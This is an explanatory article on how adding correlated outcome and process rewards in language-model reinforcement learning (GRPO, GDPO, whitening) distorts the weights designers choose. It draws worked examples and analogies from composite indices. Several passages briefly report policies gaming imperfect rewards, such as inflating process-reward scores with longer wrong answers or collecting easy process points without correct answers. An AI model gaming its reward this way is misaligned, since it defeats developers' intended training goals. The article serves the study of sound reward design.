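# Double counting when outcome and process rewards are combined in reinforcement learning

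## What are outcome and process rewards, and what does it mean to count something twice?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its outputs numerical scores and making high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text, to improve its reasoning, its use of software tools and the quality of its answers. They often score each output in several ways, such as whether the final answer is correct and whether the steps leading to it were sound, and add the scores together. Double counting happens when two scores partly measure the same thing, so that it enters the total twice and may carry more weight in training than the developers intended.

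### How a language model learns from rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it assigns probabilities to possible outputs. For each prompt, such as a math problem, the training program samples one or more complete outputs, called rollouts, from the policy. A scoring procedure then gives each rollout a number, called the reward. The scorer can be a short program that compares the final answer with a known solution, or a second model trained to judge quality.

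In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) contrasts the method with instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a given text token by token. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works on the whole response and teaches the model which responses are better and which to avoid, without giving it one to copy. Lambert adds that the reward is at best a proxy for what the developers want, so a policy can over-optimize it.

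The update follows a rule known as the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a rollout, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $J$ the expected reward and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy produces $y$. Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes that rollout more likely. The advantage $A$ sets how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a rollout with zero advantage contributes nothing.

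The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, usually an estimate of the policy's average reward on that prompt. Without a baseline, rewards that are all positive would push up the probability of every sampled rollout, including bad ones, and it would take a very large sample to separate the good from the bad. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that a baseline that does not depend on the chosen output cancels from the expected update, because the probabilities of all possible outputs always sum to one. A well-chosen baseline also makes the update much less noisy.

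Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the work on combined rewards, takes its baseline from the rollouts themselves. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, sample a group of $G$ rollouts for one prompt, score them $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, and compute

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

This step is group normalisation. If one of four rollouts is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Every token of a rollout receives the same value. Training then adjusts the policy to maximise the following quantity, averaged first over the tokens of each rollout and then over the rollouts of the group:

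$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of token $t$ divided by its probability when the policy produced the rollout, and $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ is the same ratio limited to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Taking the smaller of the two products removes any gain from moving the ratio outside that range. The term $D_{i,t}$, scaled by $\beta$, penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. Rewards enter this expression only through $A_i$.

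In the original work $r_i$ was a single score from a single reward model. Later users had several rewards and, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe the common practice, simply added them first and normalised the total:

$$r_i = w_1 r_i^{(1)} + w_2 r_i^{(2)} + \cdots + w_K r_i^{(K)}$$

The coefficients $w_1, \ldots, w_K$ are the nominal weights, the numbers the designer writes down. (The method that Liu and colleagues propose reverses the order and normalises each reward separately before adding.)

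### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward is a score for the final result of a rollout. A process reward is a score for the intermediate steps or for the overall quality of the reasoning. It often comes from a process reward model (PRM), which is trained to grade steps.

Suppose a model has to find the original price of a shirt that costs 40 euros after a 20 per cent discount. An outcome reward is 1 for the answer 50 and 0 for anything else. A process reward grades each line of the working, first on whether the rollout states that 40 is 80 per cent of the original price, then on whether it divides 40 by 0.8. A rollout that reaches 50 by guessing gets the full outcome reward but should get little process reward. A rollout that sets the problem up correctly but makes a mistake in the division gets no outcome reward, even though most of its steps are right.

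Tool use has the same two levels. Suppose an agent, a model that acts through software, must answer a question by searching a database. The outcome reward compares its answer with a reference answer. Process rewards depend on the steps it took, for instance whether it repeated a search. *What Broke & Why* (2026) trained a tool-using agent on a weighted sum of such rewards, with one term for correctness and others for grounding (whether the answer is based on what the tools returned), cost and redundancy.

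Designers combine outcome and process rewards because their weaknesses differ. Outcome rewards are reliable where code can check the answer, but they are sparse. If all $G$ rollouts for a prompt are wrong, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The same happens if all the rollouts are right. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gives the probability of such an uninformative group as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that a single rollout is correct. With eight rollouts and a 5 per cent chance of success, about two groups in three are uninformative. Agrawal and colleagues also tested a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, all its rollouts failed on 45.6 per cent of the prompts in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 82.9 per cent of those in the harder DAPO-MATH. After one pass of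 GRPO, the figures were still 39.9 and 78.2 per cent.

Sparseness causes another problem even when some rollouts succeed. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which studies agents that operate graphical interfaces, points out that the outcome advantage is the same for every action in a rollout, whether a useful click or a redundant one. Its method keeps the outcome advantage and adds a process advantage that differs from action to action. *DeepSeekMath* offers early evidence that finer scores help. Shao and colleagues tried a process version of GRPO, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones. On two benchmarks, a model with 1.3 billion parameters did better with this version than with outcome scores alone.

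Process rewards are dense but fallible. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a policy directly on combined PRM scores, those scores climbed while the share of correct answers stayed flat. The wrong answers that the PRM rated highly generally had more words and more steps than the wrong answers it rated poorly. Hand-written process terms have a similar weakness. In *What Broke & Why*, the agent could earn points for good behaviour whether or not its answer was right, and these were often the easier points to earn. The two rewards are summed because the outcome reward ties the policy to results and the process reward supplies a signal where the outcome has none.

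### Correlation and double counting

Two rewards are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together from rollout to rollout. The correlation coefficient measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 when one reward is a rising straight-line function of the other, and 0 when they have no linear relation. In code generation, for example, one reward might be given for a program that runs and another for a program that passes all its tests. A program that crashes cannot pass, so a program that earns the second reward always earns the first. *CorrGRPO* (2026) trained a model on these two rewards with equal weights. After the share of programs that ran had levelled off, the share that passed kept rising, from about 0.36 to 0.54, and the correlation between the rewards also rose overall. The correlation therefore depends on the policy at a given stage of training as well as on the two rewards,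 and it can change even when the weights are fixed.

The part of the variation that two rewards have in common is their shared component. Write the rewards as $r^{(1)} = s + u_1$ and $r^{(2)} = s + u_2$, where $s$ is the shared component and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are unrelated to it and to each other. The weighted sum is then

$$w_1 r^{(1)} + w_2 r^{(2)} = (w_1 + w_2)\,s + w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2$$

The designer chose the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the shared variation $s$ receives both. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) describes shared variation as counting once for every reward that carries it. Double counting occurs when this gives $s$ more weight than the designer intended.

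Double counting can determine which of two responses the training favours. Suppose a designer wants correctness and clarity to count equally, and the policy produces two responses, X and Y.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Clarity | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Total with correctness counted once | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Total with correctness counted twice | 2.1 | 2.2 |

When we count correctness once, response X beats response Y by 1.5 to 1.3. If we add another reward that repeats the correctness score, perhaps under the name "quality of reasoning", Y wins by 2.2 to 2.1, although neither response has changed and every nominal weight is still 1.

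Group normalisation makes the reversal larger than the totals suggest. If X and Y are the only two rollouts in the group, GRPO (with the sample standard deviation) gives X an advantage of 0.71 and Y −0.71 in the first case, and the signs swap in the second. The second update therefore makes Y more likely and X less likely, as strongly as the first would have done the opposite. A partial copy of the correctness score can also reverse the ranking. If the added reward equals a fraction of that score plus a part on which X and Y tie, Y overtakes X once the fraction exceeds two thirds.

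The example needs the clarity reward to show the effect of double counting. If correctness were the only reward, counting it twice would double every total and every standard deviation, so the advantages would not change. Double counting distorts training only by reducing the relative weight of other rewards in the sum.

This kind of overlap can occur without careless copying. Many developers grade open-ended writing with a rubric, a list of written criteria that a model checks one by one. The system in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) deducts points for each violated item and merges repeated reports of the same item, but it can still deduct points twice when two items have different identifiers and overlapping meanings. For example, if a rubric included both "gives no evidence for its claims" and "cites no sources", one missing reference could lead to two deductions.

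### Deliberate weights and repeated measurements

A designer may want correctness to count double. Writing $2 \times \text{correctness} + \text{clarity}$ for that reason is not a mistake, even though it gives the same totals for X and Y as the last row of the table. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), for example, adjusts for the spread of each reward, then multiplies the reward for covering the right topics by 2 and leaves the one for length at 1. It treats the factor as a setting to tune on held-out data. A deliberate weight of 2 has the same arithmetic effect as an exact duplicate, but the designer can see the factor, test it and change it. The extra weight from an overlap appears nowhere in the formula and changes with the correlation. If a designer discovers an overlap and keeps it because they like its effect, the extra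 weight becomes deliberate too.

Repeated measurement is harder to tell apart from double counting, because it too produces correlated rewards. Suppose two graders score correctness independently, and each score is the true value plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the true value of response Y is 0.3 higher than that of response X, one grader will rank them in the wrong order about one time in seven, while the average of both graders will do so about one time in fifteen. The graders' agreement is therefore evidence, which a designer would lose by discarding one of them as redundant. Agrawal and colleagues rely on a related idea when they credit each step with the PRM scores of the steps that follow, because a single score may be wrong and the later steps give further evidence on whether the step was useful.

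In the notation above, each grader's score is again $s + u$, but here $s$ is the true correctness and the $u$ terms are errors that the designer wants to remove. With an outcome reward and a process reward, $u_2$ may be what the process reward was meant to measure, such as sound reasoning that correctness alone does not reveal. The two situations can have the same correlation coefficient, so a designer cannot use it to tell them apart. The treatment also differs, because subtracting the shared component from a pair of repeated measurements would remove the signal and leave the noise. Averaging the pair keeps the evidence and leaves correctness at its intended weight, so X still leads by 1.5 to 1.3 apart from the remaining error. Adding the pair gives the same accuracy but doubles the weight on correctness. All of this depends on the errors being independent. If two graders both overrate long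 answers, they will agree on a long wrong one, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

Whether an overlap needs correcting depends on what the designer meant the weights to apply to. Suppose the outcome reward has a weight of 1 and the process reward has a weight of 0.5. If the designer meant 0.5 to apply to the whole process score, including any part that varies with correctness, then the correlation needs no correction, as Olaleye and colleagues note. If the designer meant 0.5 as the value of good reasoning beyond a correct answer, the plain sum gives correctness too much weight. Olaleye and colleagues base their method on a reading close to the second, with the intuition that a weight of 0.3 on length should not grow merely because length correlates with accuracy. Measuring the rewards and their correlations can't show which reading the designer intended, because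 they are the same under both.

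## What does adding correlated rewards do to the chosen weights?

Once rewards are on a common scale, their nominal weights and their correlations determine how much each one influences the total. A reward standardised as in group normalisation has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation matrix $S$ has ones on its diagonal and the correlation $\rho_{jk}$ between rewards $j$ and $k$ in row $j$ and column $k$.

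### The arithmetic of a weighted sum

Let $a_1, \ldots, a_K$ be the standardised rewards, $w = (w_1, \ldots, w_K)$ the nominal weights and $T$ the total:

$$T = w_1 a_1 + \cdots + w_K a_K$$

The covariance of $T$ with a reward measures how far the two rise and fall together. Olaleye and colleagues write it as

$$\operatorname{Cov}(T, a_k) = (Sw)_k = w_k + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j \rho_{jk}$$

Each reward's effective weight is its chosen weight plus every other reward's weight multiplied by the correlation between the two. Suppose the outcome reward has a weight of 1, the process reward has a weight of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.8. The effective weight, which is the reward's covariance with the total, is 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 for the outcome reward and 0.5 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.3 for the process reward. The designer chose a ratio of two to one, but the total covaries almost equally with both rewards.

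If the relation between the two rewards is linear, rollouts that score one standard deviation above the mean on the process reward have a total reward that averages 1.3 above its mean. The process reward contributes only 0.5 of this. The other 0.8 comes from the outcome reward, which tends to be high in the same rollouts.

To see what enters twice, split the process reward $a_2$ into the part that the outcome reward $a_1$ predicts, which is $0.8a_1$, and a remainder $e = a_2 - 0.8a_1$. The total becomes

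$$T = a_1 + 0.5a_2 = 1.4a_1 + 0.5e$$

The remainder keeps its weight of 0.5, while the effective weight on the outcome rises from 1 to 1.4. If the designer meant 0.5 to be the value of good reasoning beyond a correct answer, the extra 0.4 is the double count. Lowering the outcome reward's coefficient from 1 to 0.6 would cancel it.

The variance of the total shows the overlap from another side:

$$\operatorname{Var}(T) = w^\top S w = \sum_k w_k^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j w_k \rho_{jk}$$

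In the example, the variance of the combined reward is 1 + 0.25 + 0.8 = 2.05. The last term, the cross term, is the variance added by the correlation between the rewards, and it makes up 39 per cent of the total. The component that the rewards share accounts for 88 per cent if each reward is a shared part $s$ plus an unrelated part, as in the model used earlier. In that model, $s$ has a variance of 0.8 and a total weight of 1.5, so it contributes $1.5^2 \times 0.8 = 1.8$ of the 2.05.

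Olaleye and colleagues use a split that treats the rewards alike. They transform them into uncorrelated components $c = S^{-1/2}a$, one for each reward, where $S^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix that gives $S$ when multiplied by itself and $S^{-1/2}$ is its inverse. In terms of these components the total is

$$T = (S^{1/2}w)^\top c$$

For the example,

$$S^{1/2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.894 & 0.447 \\ 0.447 & 0.894 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{1/2}w = \begin{pmatrix} 1.12 \\ 0.89 \end{pmatrix}$$

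The components therefore have weights in a ratio of 1.25 to 1, rather than the 2 to 1 that the designer chose. Each component has a correlation of 0.894 with its own reward and 0.447 with the other.

Many other transformations also produce uncorrelated components, and the effective weights for the same total depend on which components we choose. If we keep the outcome reward as it is and rescale the remainder $e$ to a variance of 1, the weights are 1.4 on the outcome reward and 0.3 on $e$. If we keep the process reward and rescale the remainder of the outcome reward in the same way, the weights are 1.3 on the process reward and 0.6 on that remainder. Olaleye and colleagues prefer the symmetric version because its components stay as close as possible to the original rewards and do not depend on the order in which the designer lists them.

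### Differences in scale

GRPO adds raw rewards, and their standard deviations usually differ. A raw reward equals its mean plus its standard deviation times its standardised version, $r_k = \mu_k + \sigma_k a_k$, so the sum is

$$\sum_k w_k r_k = \sum_k w_k \mu_k + \sum_k w_k \sigma_k a_k$$

Group normalisation subtracts the first term, which is the same for every rollout. So when the nominal weights are equal, GRPO weights each standardised reward by the original reward's standard deviation, as Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, the reward for correct tool calls runs from −3 to 3 and the reward for correct format is 0 or 1. If half the rollouts received the minimum of each reward and half the maximum, the standard deviations would be 3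 and 0.5, and correctness would have six times the influence of format at the same nominal weight.

The imbalance also shifts as the policy improves. When a share $p$ of rollouts earns a reward that is either 0 or 1, the reward's standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when half of the rollouts earn it and about 0.2 when 96 per cent do. A format reward therefore loses influence once the policy has learned the format.

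Liu and colleagues remove the effect of scale with Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO). GDPO applies group normalisation to each reward separately, sums the results using the nominal weights, and then normalises the sums over the whole batch (all rollouts for all prompts in one update). The last step keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards. The weights now apply to standardised rewards, but those rewards are still correlated, so everything derived from $S$ above still applies.

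Liu and colleagues designed GDPO to keep distinctions that GRPO loses, not to address correlation between rewards. With two rollouts and two rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the rollouts' total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. GDPO assigns the same advantages for totals of 0 and 1, but −1.41 and 1.41 for totals of 0 and 2, because Liu and colleagues think a rollout that earns both rewards should get a stronger signal than a rollout that earns one.

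That reasoning depends on each reward measuring a separate achievement. If the second reward largely copies the first, a single success earns both, and GDPO still doubles the advantage. This happens only on prompts where both rewards vary and agree, so the overlap can give some prompts, as well as some rewards, more weight in the update.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool calling, mathematics and programming. For tool calling, they trained two small Qwen models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per prompt, and averaged the results over five runs. For mathematics, they trained three models for 500 steps on about 40,000 competition-level problems, with 16 rollouts per prompt. They gave one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives the results on a standard tool-calling benchmark and on AIME, a difficult mathematics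 competition.

| Task and model size | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, 3 billion | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
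| AIME, 7 billion | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| AIME, 4 billion | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the length limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO in every row, though on AIME both methods left the models less accurate than before training, because the length limit led to fewer correct answers. On four easier mathematics benchmarks, neither method was consistently more accurate with the two larger models. In programming, where the main reward was the share of tests passed, GDPO raised the pass rate on all four test sets when the only other reward was for length. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, it rose from 63.2 to 65.8 per cent. When a third reward was added for programs that run without errors, pass rates were about equal, and GDPO did better on length and errors.

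These comparisons support normalising the rewards separately. They do not vary the correlation between the rewards, so they cannot measure how much harm the remaining overlap does.

In the same work, Liu and colleagues tested how closely the 7-billion-parameter model's behaviour matched the nominal weights. They fixed the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of answers over the length limit hardly changed down to 0.5, and it rose clearly on AIME only at 0.25. They argue that length is much easier to improve than correctness, so the policy maximises the length reward at almost any weight. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, lower weights led steadily to more long answers. A mismatch between the nominal weights and the trained behaviour is therefore not enough to diagnose double counting, since differences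 in difficulty between rewards can also cause one.

### What a weight is supposed to mean

Olaleye and colleagues distinguish three things a designer may want the weights to apply to: the raw rewards, the uncorrelated components, and the covariances with the total.

With weights on the raw rewards, the designer wants to maximise a weighted sum of the average rewards. Correlation then needs no correction, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages however the rewards are related:

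$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k w_k r_k\Big] = \sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{E}[r_k]$$

Neither the right-hand side nor its gradient contains a correlation, so the weights are exchange rates. With weights of 1 on outcome reward and 0.5 on process reward, a designer will give up one point of outcome reward for two points of process reward, whether the correlation is 0 or 0.8. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes weights in the same way for composite indicators, which combine several statistics into one score. The ratio of two weights gives the rise in one indicator that offsets a one-unit fall in the other.

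With weights of this kind, the effect of reward scale in GRPO is also not an error. A designer who lets correctness run from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1 may have chosen those ranges on purpose, and the raw sum preserves them. GDPO, however, changes the exchange rates between rewards. Olaleye and colleagues show that it replaces $w_k$ on each prompt with $w_k/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ among the rollouts for that prompt. This matters little for rewards of 0 or 1 with four rollouts per prompt, since the standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58 whenever the reward varies. It can matter a great deal for a continuous reward. The length reward in their experiments varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among otherwise acceptable outputs, and GDPO stretches these small differences to the same spread as a difference between right and wrong.

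A designer may instead want weights of 1 and 0.5 on the uncorrelated components $c$. The weights on the rewards must then be $S^{-1/2}w$, which whitening computes. In the example, these are 1.12 for the outcome reward and exactly 0 for the process reward. The process reward drops out because the outcome reward already contains the two components in the ratio 0.894 to 0.447, which is the two-to-one ratio the designer wanted.

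The remaining possibility is that the designer meant 1 and 0.5 to be the rewards' covariances with the total. This requires weights of $S^{-1}w$, which Olaleye and colleagues mention but do not pursue. Here the weights are 1.67 and −0.83, so the designer would have to penalise good process scores to give the process reward its intended influence.

| What the weights 1 and 0.5 apply to | Weight needed on the outcome reward | Weight needed on the process reward |
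|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | 1 | 0.5 |
| Uncorrelated components | 1.12 | 0 |
| Covariances with the total | 1.67 | −0.83 |

The table assumes that both rewards have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.8. With the same two numbers, a designer may therefore need to add the process reward, ignore it or subtract it, depending on which row applies. To use the first row, the designer needs to know what one point of each reward is worth. The other two rows also require an estimate of the correlation.

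### Nominal weights in rankings and indices

People who build composite indicators have faced this problem for decades, because readers assume the published weights show how important each variable is. Paruolo and colleagues trace the term "effective weight" to psychometric work by Stanley and Wang from 1968. A variable's effective weight is the covariance of the weighted variable with the index, divided by the variance of the index. In the example above, the effective weights are 68 per cent for the outcome reward and 32 per cent for the process reward, but they would be 80 and 20 per cent if the rewards were uncorrelated.

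Paruolo and colleagues object that an effective weight can be negative, so it is not a true share of the variance, and that it misses nonlinear relations. They instead use the average fraction by which the variance of the index would fall if one variable were held fixed. When the relation is linear, this fraction is the squared correlation between the variable and the index. In the example, it is 96 per cent for the outcome reward and 82 per cent for the process reward. The two add up to more than 100 per cent because fixing one reward also narrows the range of the other.

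Their introductory example is a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administrative work. She standardises the three scores and weights them equally. Publications are uncorrelated with the other two, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. The squared correlation with the final score is 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the others. A researcher could fairly complain that publications count for about a third as much as teaching, although they have equal weights in the formula. The same reasoning applies to a sum of one outcome reward and two process rewards that are correlated with each other.

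Real indices also show gaps between the chosen weights and each variable's actual importance. The 2009 Human Development Index combined life expectancy, literacy, school enrolment and income per head, with weights from 11 to 33 per cent. Correlations between these variables ranged from 0.70 to 0.81. Paruolo and colleagues found that fixing any one of them would reduce the variance of the index by 77 to 84 per cent, so all four mattered about equally, and they called the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20 per cent but only 9 per cent of the total importance, even though correlations between the variables were low, averaging 0.24.

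Negative correlations have the opposite effect. The Sustainable Society Index gave equal weights to "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world", but holding the first constant would remove about two thirds of the index's variance, while holding the second constant would remove about a tenth. Paruolo and colleagues attribute this difference to negative correlations among the parts of the index.

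They also calculated, for five indices, which weights would produce the importance the developers stated. In four of them, at least one weight had to be negative, as in the last row of the table above. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, whose two parts would have needed weights of 0.16 and 0.41 to matter equally.

Such calculations show what drives the differences between countries or universities in a fixed dataset. They apply only partly to rewards, because training changes the rollouts used to estimate the correlations. Also, a reward that nearly every rollout earns can contribute little to the differences in current totals but still keep the policy from abandoning the behaviour it reinforces.

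### Measuring the overlap

Olaleye and colleagues use two measures. One is the angle between $w$ and $S^{1/2}w$, taken as two arrows, which is zero if the uncorrelated components have the same relative weights as the designer wrote down. The other is the variance ratio

$$\kappa = \frac{w^\top S w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

The denominator of $\kappa$, the sum of the squared weights, is the variance the total would have if the rewards were uncorrelated. The cross terms make up a share $1 - 1/\kappa$ of the actual variance. For weights of 1 and 0.5 at a correlation of 0.8, the angle is 12.1 degrees, $\kappa$ is 1.64 and the share is 39 per cent, as before.

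The angle does not always detect correlation between rewards. If two rewards have equal weights, $S^{1/2}$ lengthens the weight vector without turning it, so the angle is zero even at a correlation of 0.99. If a third reward with the same weight is added, uncorrelated with the other two, and those two have a correlation of 0.9, the angle is 8.1 degrees because the pair gains weight relative to the third. The variance ratio reflects the overlap in both cases, but it does not show which reward gained at the expense of which. A high ratio also does not mean larger updates. Both GDPO and the whitening method of Olaleye and colleagues rescale the advantages across the batch, so $\kappa$ describes only the composition of the total.

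Bai and colleagues propose a measure they call effective information efficiency, which is the product of two terms. One compares the weights on the standardised rewards with equal weights, so it also marks down a designer who deliberately counts one reward double. The other term concerns correlation, and for two rewards it is

$$\eta = \frac{1}{1 + |\rho|}$$

It equals 1 for two uncorrelated rewards and 0.56 for two rewards with a correlation of 0.8. For more than two rewards, it is the number of rewards divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the entries of $S$.

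Dropping the signs makes correlations of −0.8 and 0.8 look equally redundant, but they have opposite effects on the variance of the total. With equal weights, that variance is 3.6 at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.4 at −0.8, compared with 2 for uncorrelated rewards, because positively correlated rewards count their common part twice and negatively correlated ones cancel. Bai and colleagues acknowledge the cancellation but count both cases as a loss of independent information. This is misleading for someone looking for double counting, since a negative correlation often reflects a real conflict, such as that between thoroughness and brevity, which the designer introduced the weights to settle.

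The normalised rewards can even cancel completely in a case that Liu and colleagues give as an advantage of GDPO. Of three rollouts, two earn only the first reward and one earns only the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO provides no learning signal. They write that GDPO would yield non-zero advantages here. Each normalised reward is non-zero, but the two have a correlation of −1, so with equal weights they sum to zero for every rollout.

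All of these measures also depend on which rollouts the correlation includes. For example, suppose an easy and a hard programming prompt have four rollouts each, the outcome reward is the share of tests passed, and the process reward is a score for the reasoning.

| Prompt | Rollout | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| | 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| | 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
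| | 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hard | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| | 6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| | 7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| | 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Within each prompt the correlation is zero, because a rollout that passes more tests is no more likely to have a high process score. Over all eight rollouts it is 0.9, because both rewards are higher on the easy prompt. If we keep only rollouts 2, 3, 6 and 7, the correlation is −1 within each prompt and still 0.8 overall.

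GRPO and GDPO compare a rollout only with others for the same prompt, so differences in difficulty between prompts do not affect their advantages. A correction based on the pooled correlation of 0.9 would therefore remove an overlap that is not there. The pooled correlation is relevant for a method that subtracts one mean for the whole batch, because such a method does use the differences between prompts.

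### How large the overlap is in practice

Olaleye and colleagues measured the overlap while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software functions. They ran the training with two, three and four rewards, adding one to the set each time. The table lists covariances calculated from the average correlations they report, along with their own figures for the angle and the share of the cross terms.

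| Rewards | Nominal weights | Covariances with the total | Angle | Share of variance from cross terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, format | 1, 0.5 | 1.32, 1.15 | 9.6° | 34% |
| Accuracy, format, length | 1, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.51, 1.38, 1.34 | 16.0° | 49% |
| Accuracy, format, length, structure | 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.65, 1.55, 1.51, 1.48 | 20.7° | 57% |

With four rewards, the largest nominal weight is five times the smallest, but the largest covariance with the total is only 11 per cent above the smallest. The total therefore varies with each reward about equally, as the Human Development Index does with its components.

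The setting favours a large overlap because the training program gave the other rewards only when accuracy was above zero, so all the rewards were zero whenever accuracy was. The correlation between accuracy and the other rewards averaged about 0.65, and the correlations among the others averaged about 0.80. In the run with two rewards, the running estimate of the correlation varied from 0.53 to 0.87.

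More importantly, the correlations are pooled over all prompts in the batch, so the angles and shares describe a sum in which rewards are normalised over the batch. The correlations within prompts would apply to GDPO, but Olaleye and colleagues did not record them. The rise from 9.6 to 20.7 degrees also does not show the effect of the number of rewards alone, because each step adds a particular reward.

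A comparable figure for long written work comes from an evaluation, with no training involved. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, gave 70 management consulting tasks to three AI research agents and had the 210 responses scored in two ways. About 15 yes-or-no checks per task, called verifiers, tested for specific facts and results. Former consultants also rated each response from 0 to 3 on five criteria: accuracy of the data, rigour of the analysis, relevance, correct execution and format. The combined score weights the share of checks passed and the average rating equally.

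The Spearman correlation between the two halves, which compares the ranks of the scores rather than their values, was 0.80 over all responses and between 0.75 and 0.77 for each agent separately. If the Pearson correlation were also 0.80 and both halves had the same spread, the cross term would make up 44 per cent of the variance of the combined score. The five criteria were also correlated, at about 0.60 on average, with the highest correlation, 0.74, between accuracy of the data and correct execution. Asthana and colleagues conclude that the rubric probably measures two or three underlying qualities rather than five.

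They also tried other weightings of the two halves, and no agent's average score moved by more than 1.5 points out of 100. This is weak evidence about overlap, because each agent's averages on the two halves were within a few points of each other, so new weights would barely change its overall average whatever the correlation between the halves.

The correlation of 0.80 might not hold if these two scores were used as training rewards. Each agent answered each task only once, so even the figures for single agents compare responses to different tasks, and easy tasks raise both scores. GRPO and GDPO would depend on the correlation among several responses to the same task, which could be higher or lower.

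## Why do outcome and process rewards overlap?

Developers often derive process rewards from the outcome reward. Some process rewards estimate the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer. Others come from a model trained only on whether past answers were correct, and others are given only to rollouts with a correct answer. We can see from the formulas of these rewards which part of the outcome they repeat, before measuring any correlation.

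### Rewards for the chance of success

Human grading of every step is expensive, so many developers estimate a step's value by sampling. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to stop a solution after a given step and sample several completions from there. The fraction that reach the correct answer estimates the chance of success from that point. For a ten-step solution with eight completions per step, this takes 80 completions (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*).

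Suppose a policy solves a problem in 40 per cent of its attempts. In one rollout of three steps, the chance of success is 0.6 after the first step, 0.5 after the second and 1 after the third, which gives the correct answer. A process reward that pays the change in this chance gives the steps 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5. These gains add up to 0.6, the final chance minus the initial one, because every value in between enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If $p_h$ is the chance of success after step $h$, and the chance after the last step $H$ equals the outcome reward $R$, then

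$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} (p_h - p_{h-1}) = R - p_0$$

Adding the gains to the outcome reward gives $2R - p_0$, which is 1.6 for this rollout. A rollout that fails gets −0.4, whatever its intermediate steps. The gap in reward between success and failure is therefore 2 instead of 1. The constant $p_0$ is the same for every rollout of the prompt, so subtracting the baseline removes it.

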